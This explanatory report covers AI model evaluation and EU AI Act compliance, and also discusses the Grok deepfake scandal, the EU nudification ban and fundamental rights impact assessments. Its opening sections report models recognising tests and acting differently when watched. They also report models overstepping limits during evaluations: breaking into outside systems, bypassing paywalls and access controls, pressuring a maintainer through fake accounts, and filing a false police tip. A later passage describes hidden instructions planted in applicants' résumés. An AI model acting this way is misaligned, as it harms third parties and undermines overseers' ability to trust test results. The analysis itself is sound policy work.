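A test is most informative when the model behaves as it would in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as intended. The Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also gives this figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning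 that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

A passed test could be much weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 trials and sees no failures. Taken at face value, this result puts the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those trials, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 40 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 7%. Those 40 may also be unrepresentative, since the model might have missed the signs of a test because the tasks were unusually simple.

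A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for such changes in its own audits, using tools that read a model's internal states and a judge that scored each transcript. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers of the system card cannot correct for the effect.

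Anthropic has sometimes set results aside for this reason. Willison (2025) quotes a passage in which the company declined to report full results from tests that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had shown many clear signs of recognising these scenarios, so the company did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real emergency. Withholding the full results was more honest than publishing a reassuring number, but customers still do not know how the model would behave.

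When a model suspects that it is being tested, the results are least reliable for tests of what it chooses to do, such as whether it deceives a user or respects a limit on its access to personal files. Suspicion affects tests of ability less, because a model that cannot understand a Somali patient will not understand her any better if it suspects a test. Suspicion could also make a model look worse than it is, if the model takes risks because it believes that nothing around it is real.

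### When a test reaches other people

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the open internet. All four tests came from the same outside partner.

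AISI had a similar problem in July, although it had deliberately given the models internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. The models' task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI found no real-world harm but called the incident serious.

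Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers less dramatic cases from testing and ordinary work inside the company. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and notified each agency.

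Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form with a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If a false tip named someone and an officer believed it, police could question an innocent person about a murder because of an AI system that the person had never used and that nobody had deployed on them.

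Developers can easily overlook people affected in this way because they tend to assume that testing happens before anyone is at risk. These people may also be hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that had internet access, so the company didn't find an incident from January until August. It then screened about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

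Both organisations have since restricted their tests. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes live monitoring of each run and tighter controls on internet access, introduced while its riskiest cyber tests were on hold. These measures protect outsiders but make the tests less realistic. Testers learn less about what a model would do online when it cannot reach the internet, and the model may detect from the missing connection that it is in a test. California has sued OpenAI over another incident, in which agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

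### What the AI Act requires of developers

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models apply to the model itself, however customers use it. Article 53 covers all developers of these models, with some exceptions for free and open-source ones. Developers must keep technical documentation, including how they tested the model and what they found, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. The software firm in the hiring example could therefore expect an account of the model's limits.

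However, the article does not require the developer to run any particular test for bias. The annex listing the documentation's contents includes methods for detecting identifiable biases in data, but only "where applicable". A developer that had tested hiring decisions poorly could comply by accurately describing its limited testing.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, roughly those powerful and widespread enough to cause harm across the European Union. Kierans and colleagues explain that the law presumes a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Developers of these models must evaluate them by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the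 AI Office without undue delay.

Lawyers could disagree about whether this covers the rejected applicant. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and a biased model used by thousands of employers would do such harm on a large scale. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the AI company could argue that much weaker models also discriminate in hiring.

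The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, focuses mainly on catastrophic risks. Its safety chapter names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but they largely decide which of these count as systemic. Manipulation is the named risk closest to the GPT-4o case, although that model misled people by agreeing with them rather than by following a plan.

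The Code also covers who inside a company is responsible for a bad release. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by the European Commission in October, analyses a commitment to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. With these roles in place, the experts who felt uneasy about GPT-4o could have taken their concern to someone whose job was to pursue it, though that person would not necessarily have stopped the launch.

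The Commission can fine a developer that breaches these duties up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for giving the AI Office incorrect or misleading information. These fines do not compensate the applicant.

The AI Office could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mätzler had found supervision very cooperative until then. He takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models carry systemic risk, prepared their documents, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions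 about Article 55. The AI Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems with it, so they no longer have to rely on the developer to act.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents: how many there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment and security in response. The Commission has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

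Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have called on the Commission, in an open letter that Uuk summarises, to follow its questions with its own evaluations of models and, where necessary, with fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results. By late November the Commission was still gathering information.

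## What service providers test before offering a system

The software firm in the hiring example sells a résumé scorer built on the model that the AI company tested. Anything the firm adds can change how the model behaves, so the firm has to find out which of the AI company's test results still hold.

### What changes when a model becomes a service

Almost every service gives its model standing instructions, which the model reads before each request. Suppose a developer has checked that its model urges people with signs of a stroke to get emergency help, and a travel company then tells the model to keep answers short and stick to bookings. A customer writes from the airport that half her face has gone numb and asks for a later flight. The assistant books the flight without telling her to get help. The company's instruction, meant only to keep the assistant on the subject, has put her life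 at risk.

Connecting the model to data brings other risks. A developer may test the model only on text that testers type, but the résumé scorer reads documents from applicants, who could hide a sentence telling the model to award full marks. The developer may have tested the model against hidden instructions in general, but the firm is better placed to know that applicants have a reason to plant them. If the firm also keeps all its clients' files in one place, a question from one employer could return information about another employer's applicants and breach their privacy.

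Tools let a model act on its mistakes. If a model misreads a tenancy agreement and flags the rent as overdue, the clerk reading its output may notice the error. If the service can also send letters, the tenant may receive an eviction notice before anyone has checked for errors.

The interface determines how much of the model's answer people see. The answer might include a note that unclear dates made a résumé hard to judge, but the recruiter's screen shows only the score, 58.

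A service can also fail more often than its model did in testing because its users differ from those in the test. Suppose 2% of the conversations in a developer's test involve teenagers, and the model gives teenagers a harmful answer 1% of the time and adults 0.05% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.05%, or about 0.07%. If a firm builds a homework helper on this model and nearly all its users are teenagers, the rate will be close to 1%, about fourteen times the developer's figure.

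Several changes together can cause a fault that none of them causes alone, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o. A provider therefore needs to test the finished service, with all the changes included. Finding the cause of a fault takes more work than detecting it, because five changes that engineers can switch on or off separately give 32 (2⁵) versions to compare.

### When further training weakens safeguards

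A provider can also train a model further on its own examples, for instance to teach it legal vocabulary or a house style. This changes the model itself and can unintentionally weaken its safeguards.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models on ordinary collections of instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after the training, and a third model graded the replies. After training on one of these collections, the share of requests that received harmful replies rose from about 6% to about 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to about 16% for a small version of Llama 2.

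In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. This change did not appear in a version trained on secure code, or in one trained on the same insecure code where users asked for it to teach a security class.

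Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages may not hold for those on sale in December 2026. Betley and colleagues also selected their questions, so 20% is not the rate a customer would see in ordinary use. But both experiments are evidence against the common practice of checking only whether a model has learned its new skill. A firm that had trained Betley's model would have examined the code it wrote and might never have asked it about anything else. It is safer to repeat the developer's safety tests after any further training, though a small firm can do that only if the developer shares them.

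### The AI Act's route for a high-risk system

The AI Act lists hiring among the uses that make a system high-risk. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, the software firm will have to complete several steps to sell its scorer in the EU.

The firm must first set up risk management under Article 9 of the AI Act, and continue it for the system's whole life. It must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also consider misuse that, in the Act's definition, "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For example, a recruiter might never open a résumé that scores below 60, although the manual calls the score advisory. The firm must test the system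 before selling it, using measures and thresholds fixed in advance. Otherwise, a firm that measured a selection ratio of 0.78 between two groups could then set the pass mark at 0.75.

Article 10 requires the data used for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The firm must also look for biases in the data that could lead to discrimination. If developing a system involves no model training, these standards apply only to its test data. The software firm could argue that this exception covers it, because it rents a finished model and does no training itself. If it were right, Article 10 would not oblige anyone to examine the data used to train the model.

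Under Article 11, the firm must prepare a technical file that shows how the system complies. The file describes the test methods and the metrics for accuracy and possible discriminatory effects, and it includes test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. Authorities can ask to see the file, but the Act gives the rejected applicant no such right.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act sets no minimum. The firm chooses how to measure accuracy and reports the result in its instructions for customers, so the retailer could compare the accuracy of two scorers only if their makers had chosen the same measure.

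A conformity assessment under Article 43 checks the system against all these requirements. For a hiring tool, the firm does the assessment itself by reviewing its own quality management and technical file. It then signs a declaration that the system complies and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. Article 49 then requires the firm to register the system in an EU database.

Once the scorer is on sale, Article 72 requires the firm to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing information about the scorer's performance. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027. The firm must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. It needs a new conformity assessment if it makes a change that it did not plan for in the first one and that affects compliance or alters the system's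 purpose. These rules only partly fill the gap in guidance that Sharma and Molamohammadi found, because the firm decides which planned changes to include in its first assessment.

The Act also allows trials on real applicants before a product goes on sale. Under Article 60, the applicants must normally give informed consent, and the employer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These trials could reveal problems that tests with invented résumés would miss, such as those that arise when applicants photograph a paper résumé because they have no computer.

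### Providers that assess themselves

The Act lists eight groups of uses, including education, credit, policing and border control. Only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. Providers assess all the other systems themselves.

Self-assessment is quicker and cheaper than outside assessment, and the engineers who built a scoring system often know its weaknesses. But the provider has a product to sell, and even an honest provider can miss something, as pymetrics did when it pooled data across employers. An outside assessor might have asked for selection rates for each position.

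A provider can even decide that a system with a listed use is not high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm and only does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, looks for departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepares for a human assessment. A program that sorts résumés into folders by language would probably qualify. The scorer almost certainly would not qualify, because rating an applicant's suitability is profiling, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

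A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before the sale and register the system, and authorities can ask for the document. In 2026 the European Union kept these duties but shortened the register entry, which no longer has to include a summary of the provider's grounds. A trade union can still look up which exception a provider relied on, but not why the provider thought it applied. This makes it harder for outsiders to spot a scoring system that its maker has labelled a preparatory tool.

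### Later dates, and whom the delay protects

The amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties on high-risk systems:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union says it delayed the rules because technical standards were not ready and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The standards would tell a provider how to show, for example, that a scorer is accurate enough, and a provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. Legislators concluded that the added cost of starting on time would not have been justified.

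A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption rewards firms for launching before December 2027 and could discourage them from improving their systems later. But few AI services stay unchanged for long, and a firm that replaced the underlying model would probably lose the exemption.

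A provider that breaches its high-risk duties will face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendments extended this rule to somewhat larger firms. A software firm with a turnover of €4 million could therefore be fined at most €120,000, which might be less than the cost of thorough testing.

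Critics of the delay object that it leaves people unprotected while companies wait for paperwork. If the retailer's scorer wrongly rejects 200 people a year, it would wrongly reject about 267 during the extra sixteen months. Discrimination and data protection law still apply, but they mostly help people who already suspect a fault, whereas the postponed duties would have made the firm look for one before anyone applied.

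The argument for longer timelines is that a duty protects nobody if there is no way to test whether it has been met. Without a standard for "appropriate" accuracy, a careless firm could choose an easy measure, pass its own assessment and display the CE mark, and the retailer would trust the product more than it deserved. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the amendments through the European Parliament, defended the longer timelines in Parliament's *AI Act* press release as a way to establish legal certainty while preserving the Act's structure.

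The late standards are a good reason to postpone the accuracy requirement, but a weaker one to postpone the rest. A firm can list foreseeable risks, keep signed test reports or test for bias by swapping the names on a few thousand résumés without a European standard. Legislators could have applied those duties first, but they did at least set fixed dates, so the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

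### Grok's image editor

The high-risk duties would not have covered the best-known failure of early 2026 even if they had applied by then, because editing photographs is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and is available on X, a social network in the same corporate group. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit other people's posted photographs with Grok. A user could reply to a woman's holiday picture and tell Grok to strip her to her underwear. Software that could do this already existed, but X put it next to millions of photographs of real people, and Grok posted the results publicly.

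The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in *Grok floods X with sexualized images* (2026) that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The group examined a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million, so the figure for children rests on roughly 100 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The group counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised and did not check which images began as photographs of real people. The number of people whom users abused in this way is therefore unknown, but it could be very large even if only a small fraction of the images began as such photographs.

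Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes how few safeguards Grok had. According to internal documents reported in the press, its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. Vergnolle argues that xAI chose to remove guardrails or not to build them for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. In a lawsuit, claimants also accuse xAI of failing to use industry-standard safeguards, a claim that no court has decided.

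### Did X assess the risk before launch?

UK and EU law both required X to consider the danger in advance. Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, a platform must assess the risk of illegal content, and again before significantly changing its design or operation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess serious risks every year and before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

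Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it four days to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. X then said it had stopped users from editing pictures into explicit images. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Ofcom welcomed this but kept the case open, and that the ICO also began an investigation. Ofcom also planned to test X and Grok in February and March, using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

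Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that Ofcom narrowed the case in October to focus on illegal content, including whether X had carried out a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment. Ofcom had found some age-restricted pornography open to accounts without age checks, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok. After X fixed it, Ofcom set aside the duties specific to children. At the start of December the case was still open and Ofcom had made no findings. If it decides that X probably broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

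Ofcom has jurisdiction partly because Grok's pictures appeared on a social network, where the law treats an AI image that a user shares like any other post. Katten's *Ofcom’s investigations into AI platforms* says the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its own user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. A companion app that encouraged a teenager to starve herself could therefore fall outside the Act.

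The European Commission opened its own investigation of X over Grok in January 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. It had not reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and judged the controls adequate. The reports treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking users' ages, which does not protect a child whose photograph an adult has altered.

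X could answer that Grok is a separate product and did not belong in those reports. Vergnolle examined how the companies and their software fit together and concluded that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The Commission has not ruled on this yet. If it accepted Grok's omission, any large platform could leave its riskiest feature out of its risk assessment by calling it a different service.

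### The new EU ban

While the investigations were still under way, EU legislators banned certain AI systems that generate sexual images, in the same regulation that delayed the high-risk duties. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the decision to the outrage over Grok. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers realistic intimate images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented, as well as child sexual abuse material.

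A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban if its system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification. This second rule fits the Grok case, because X and xAI could say they had built a general image editor. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct reported misuse. Legislators give examples such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material.

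The ban does not specify a test, but a provider can hardly show that its safeguards work without trying to get past them. For child sexual abuse material, such a test could be a crime. The regulation's preamble therefore says that the ban should not prevent testers from checking a system's compliance where national law gives them a defence.

The ban does not cover realistic pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible and the picture shows no sexually explicit activity. It would therefore not cover many of the images of adults in underwear or swimwear counted in the scandal's 3 million, although other laws might.

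The AI Office will enforce the ban for AI systems built into the largest platforms, starting with each platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. For X, it would have started with three reports that did not mention Grok. The AI Office can still investigate for itself, but because it starts with these assessments, the Commission's ruling on what belongs in them matters more.

Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions are the best response when the Commission has yet to enforce existing rules. This criticism is convincing for X, which already had a duty to assess its risks, but less so for small "nudification" websites, because the duty to assess systemic risks applies only to very large platforms and search engines. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* that fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or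 7% of worldwide turnover. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a website with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000.

The European Commission's consultation on guidelines for the EU ban on AI nudification apps runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms, as Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reports. The day after the ban took effect, people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular nudification websites, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

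## Impact assessment by the organisations that use AI

A firm that sells fraud scores to councils can test how often its scores are right, but not what each council will do to the people who score highly. Given the same score, one council might write to a family and ask for a payslip, while another might stop the family's rent money that day. An impact assessment lets the organisation using the system examine its own part in the outcome before the system affects anyone.

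### How an assessment works

Assessors describe the planned use, identify the groups it could affect and list the rights at stake. For each right, they rate how likely harm is and how severe it would be. They then choose safeguards, decide whether to go ahead, and review their answers when something changes. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to take most of these steps in a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

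The article lists what a FRIA must contain but does not explain how to rate a harm. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a fuller method for researchers who apply for EU funding. The European Commission's research department issued it as advice, not official guidance.

Suppose a city council in an EU country pays housing benefit to 40,000 households. It wants to buy software that scores every claim for fraud once a year. Investigators will examine the 2,000 highest-scoring claims, and the council will stop paying those households until the investigation ends, usually after eight weeks.

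Article 27 first requires the council to describe the process in which it will use the system, and how long and how often it will use it. A hurried assessor might describe only the software and miss the rule about stopping payments. That rule belongs to another department, so the assessor has to follow a claim from the score to the final decision to find it.

The next step is to identify the people affected, who include both claimants and the children living in the homes at risk. Some claimants may score highly for innocent reasons, such as irregular wages, a recent move from abroad or a disability that makes them miss appointments. Welfare advisers would probably know about these reasons before software engineers would.

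The council then has to identify the specific risks to these groups, using the information the provider supplied. Suppose 1% of claims, or 400, are fraudulent, and the provider reports that 60% of fraudulent claims end up in the top 2,000. Investigators would find 240 frauds, but the other 1,760 households, 88% of those under investigation, would lose eight weeks of rent money despite having done nothing wrong. Checking 2,000 claims at random would uncover only about 20 frauds, so the score is useful. But a report that said only that the score was "twelve times better than chance" would omit the harm to those 1,760 households.

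The burden may also be unequal. If foreign citizens make 10% of the claims but account for 30% of the honest households under investigation, and foreign and other claimants commit fraud at the same rate, the council will investigate about 13.3% of honest foreign claimants and 3.5% of other honest claimants. An honest foreign citizen would be nearly four times as likely as another honest claimant to lose the rent money.

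As Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, explains, Mantelero's method rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating reflects the probability of harm as well as the factors that BSR uses: its reach, its seriousness and the difficulty of undoing it. The council's ratings might look like this:

| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Rating before safeguards |
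|---|---|---|---|
| Social assistance | High | Very high | Very high |
| Equality | High | High | High |
| Effective remedy | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Data protection | Low | Medium | Low |

Social assistance gets the worst rating because a family that misses two months' rent can lose its home, and later repayment will not restore it. The remedy rating is lower because claimants can appeal, although an appeal may take longer than the investigation. The data protection rating is low because the software runs on the council's own computers and uses records the council already holds for checking claims.

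### Why a severe harm should not be averaged away

A manager who wants a single figure might count low as 1 and very high as 4. The four ratings then average 2.5, halfway between medium and high. If the assessor adds four rights that the score barely affects, such as freedom of assembly, and rates each of them low, the average falls to 1.75, which rounds to medium. The longer list makes the project look safer, although its effect on the families has not changed.

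Mantelero's method therefore produces no numerical score and does not average across rights. A family facing eviction gains nothing if the software leaves its freedom of assembly intact. Courts also examine interference with each right separately, so a council could not defend discrimination by pointing to its good data security.

Multiplying likelihood by severity causes a similar problem within a single right. An unlikely but very severe harm, such as an eviction, scores 4 (1 × 4), the same as a fairly likely, moderate harm, such as a fortnight's delay (2 × 2). The levels rank harms, but nothing shows that "very high" is exactly four times as bad as "low".

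Managers still need to compare options, and looking only at the worst rating can also mislead them. Two designs might both be rated very high for harm to social assistance, while only one also discriminates. It is better to give managers the whole table and require them to explain why they accept each serious entry.

### Safeguards and the decision

The council's most effective safeguard would be to keep paying people while it investigates, which does not involve the software. At €600 a month, stopping payments for two months withholds about €2.1 million from the 1,760 honest households. Continuing to pay would put about €288,000 at risk on the 240 fraudulent claims, and the council could try to recover that money afterwards. With this safeguard, the social assistance rating might fall from very high to medium.

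The equality rating would stay high, because foreign citizens would still face home visits and requests for bank statements nearly four times as often. The council could ask the provider which inputs cause the gap and test a version without them. If neither can explain or reduce the gap, the council has a strong reason not to buy.

Article 27 also requires the council to describe human oversight. An investigator who sees only a score of 91 has little to question, so the council might have the software show the reasons for the score and have the investigator record a decision before closing a case. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, the council must also state what it will do if the risks materialise, including who is responsible and how people can complain.

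The FRIA duty applies to the first use of a system. The council must update its answers if any become out of date, for instance if it decides to investigate 5,000 claims a year instead of 2,000. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. This saves small councils a lot of work, but a provider's assessment would not cover a local rule about stopping rent money.

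Article 27 requires the council to assess the risks, plan for them and notify the market surveillance authority, but does not expressly require it to abandon the project if a rating stays very high.

### DPIA, FRIA and HUDERIA

The council would probably also need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which the UK has kept in a modified form. A third method, HUDERIA, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted it in November 2024 as guidance that governments and companies may use or adapt.

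| | DPIA | FRIA | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any organisation's use of personal data that is likely to be high-risk | First use of most listed high-risk systems by certain deployers | Voluntary, unless a government makes it compulsory |
| Content | The processing, its necessity and proportionality, the risks and the safeguards | The process, duration and frequency of use, affected groups, specific risks, human oversight, and a plan for harm and complaints | Analysis of the context, engagement with affected people, assessment of risks and impacts, a plan to reduce them, and review |
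| Publicity | No duty to publish | Results go to the supervising authority, and public authorities also enter a summary in an EU database, part of which is closed to the public | No duty to publish |
| Sanction | Fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (£8.7 million or 2% in the UK) | National penalties, since the AI Act's list of maximum fines does not name Article 27 | None of its own |

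If a DPIA shows a high risk that the organisation cannot reduce, the GDPR requires the organisation to consult the data protection authority before it starts, and the authority can forbid the processing. The FRIA rules include no such power. Courts can also examine a DPIA, as the Court of Appeal did in the Bridges case on police face recognition, and people harmed by a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation.

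According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the FRIA applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of AI systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not apply to systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as electricity networks. The retailer in the hiring example is a private employer, so it would not need a FRIA even though its screening service is high-risk. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud would not need one either, even if it freezes the wrong accounts, because the Act excludes financial fraud detection from its credit-scoring category. Both would normally need a DPIA.

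A DPIA in principle covers risks to all of a person's rights, but Mantelero argues from an analysis of DPIAs that assessors pay limited attention to anything except data protection. They tend to justify their conclusions in data protection terms, which obscures how they weighed the other rights. The council could establish in its DPIA that its records were accurate, secure and lawfully obtained without considering how a family would pay the rent. A FRIA should assess the risks to those other rights, and the Act lets a deployer build on its DPIA instead of repeating it.

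The UK does not require a fundamental rights impact assessment. A British council would need a data protection impact assessment and, as a public body, would have to consider equality under the Equality Act 2010.

### The Commission's draft template

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs), which deployers will have to use once it is final. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote it with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The questions follow the order of Article 27, and a draft notice explains who must do a FRIA, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties.

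Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to try the questionnaire on one of their systems, with applications due by 4 December. It plans to offer an online version that deployers can fill in. The duty starts on 2 December 2027, along with the other postponed rules for listed high-risk uses.

A standard form makes it easier to compare councils' answers, and it helps organisations that have no human rights lawyer. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, had already argued for a model template. But a form cannot widen the duty or add a power to stop a project. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer federation CECU criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. For instance, the article does not oblige the council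 to speak to any claimants.

### Buying without asking

Most deployers buy AI instead of building it, so an assessment is most useful before they sign a contract, while they can still demand test results, insist on a trial or choose another supplier. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, examined this stage in a 2025 report to the Human Rights Council. It found that governments and companies were buying and using AI systems without adequate human rights due diligence, under rules that were fragmented and often had broad exceptions. It urged buyers to assess effects on human rights before buying a system and throughout its use.

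The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid is an example of what can happen without an impact assessment. From 2012 to 2020 it used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people whom staff had earlier suspected of shoplifting or causing trouble. The software compared customers' faces with tens of thousands of stored images, many of poor quality. When it reported a match, staff might follow the customer, search them, tell them to leave or call the police.

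The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection regulator, said in a December 2023 complaint that Rite Aid had not tested the accuracy of its face recognition system before using it, or asked its two suppliers whether they had tested it. One supplier had expressly declined in its contract to promise that the face recognition was accurate. Rite Aid had not considered whether false matches might affect some groups more than others. It also failed to keep poor-quality images out of the database, train staff adequately or monitor the error rate after launch.

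The system produced thousands of false matches. During one five-day period, a single stored image triggered more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mainly White ones. The FTC did not say how many people staff wrongly confronted, and the company could hardly have supplied a total because it did not monitor its errors.

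Rite Aid settled the case, accepting a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance and agreeing to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. The settlement included no fine and no payments to customers. The company disputed the allegations and said it had run only a pilot in a limited number of stores and had ended it more than three years earlier.

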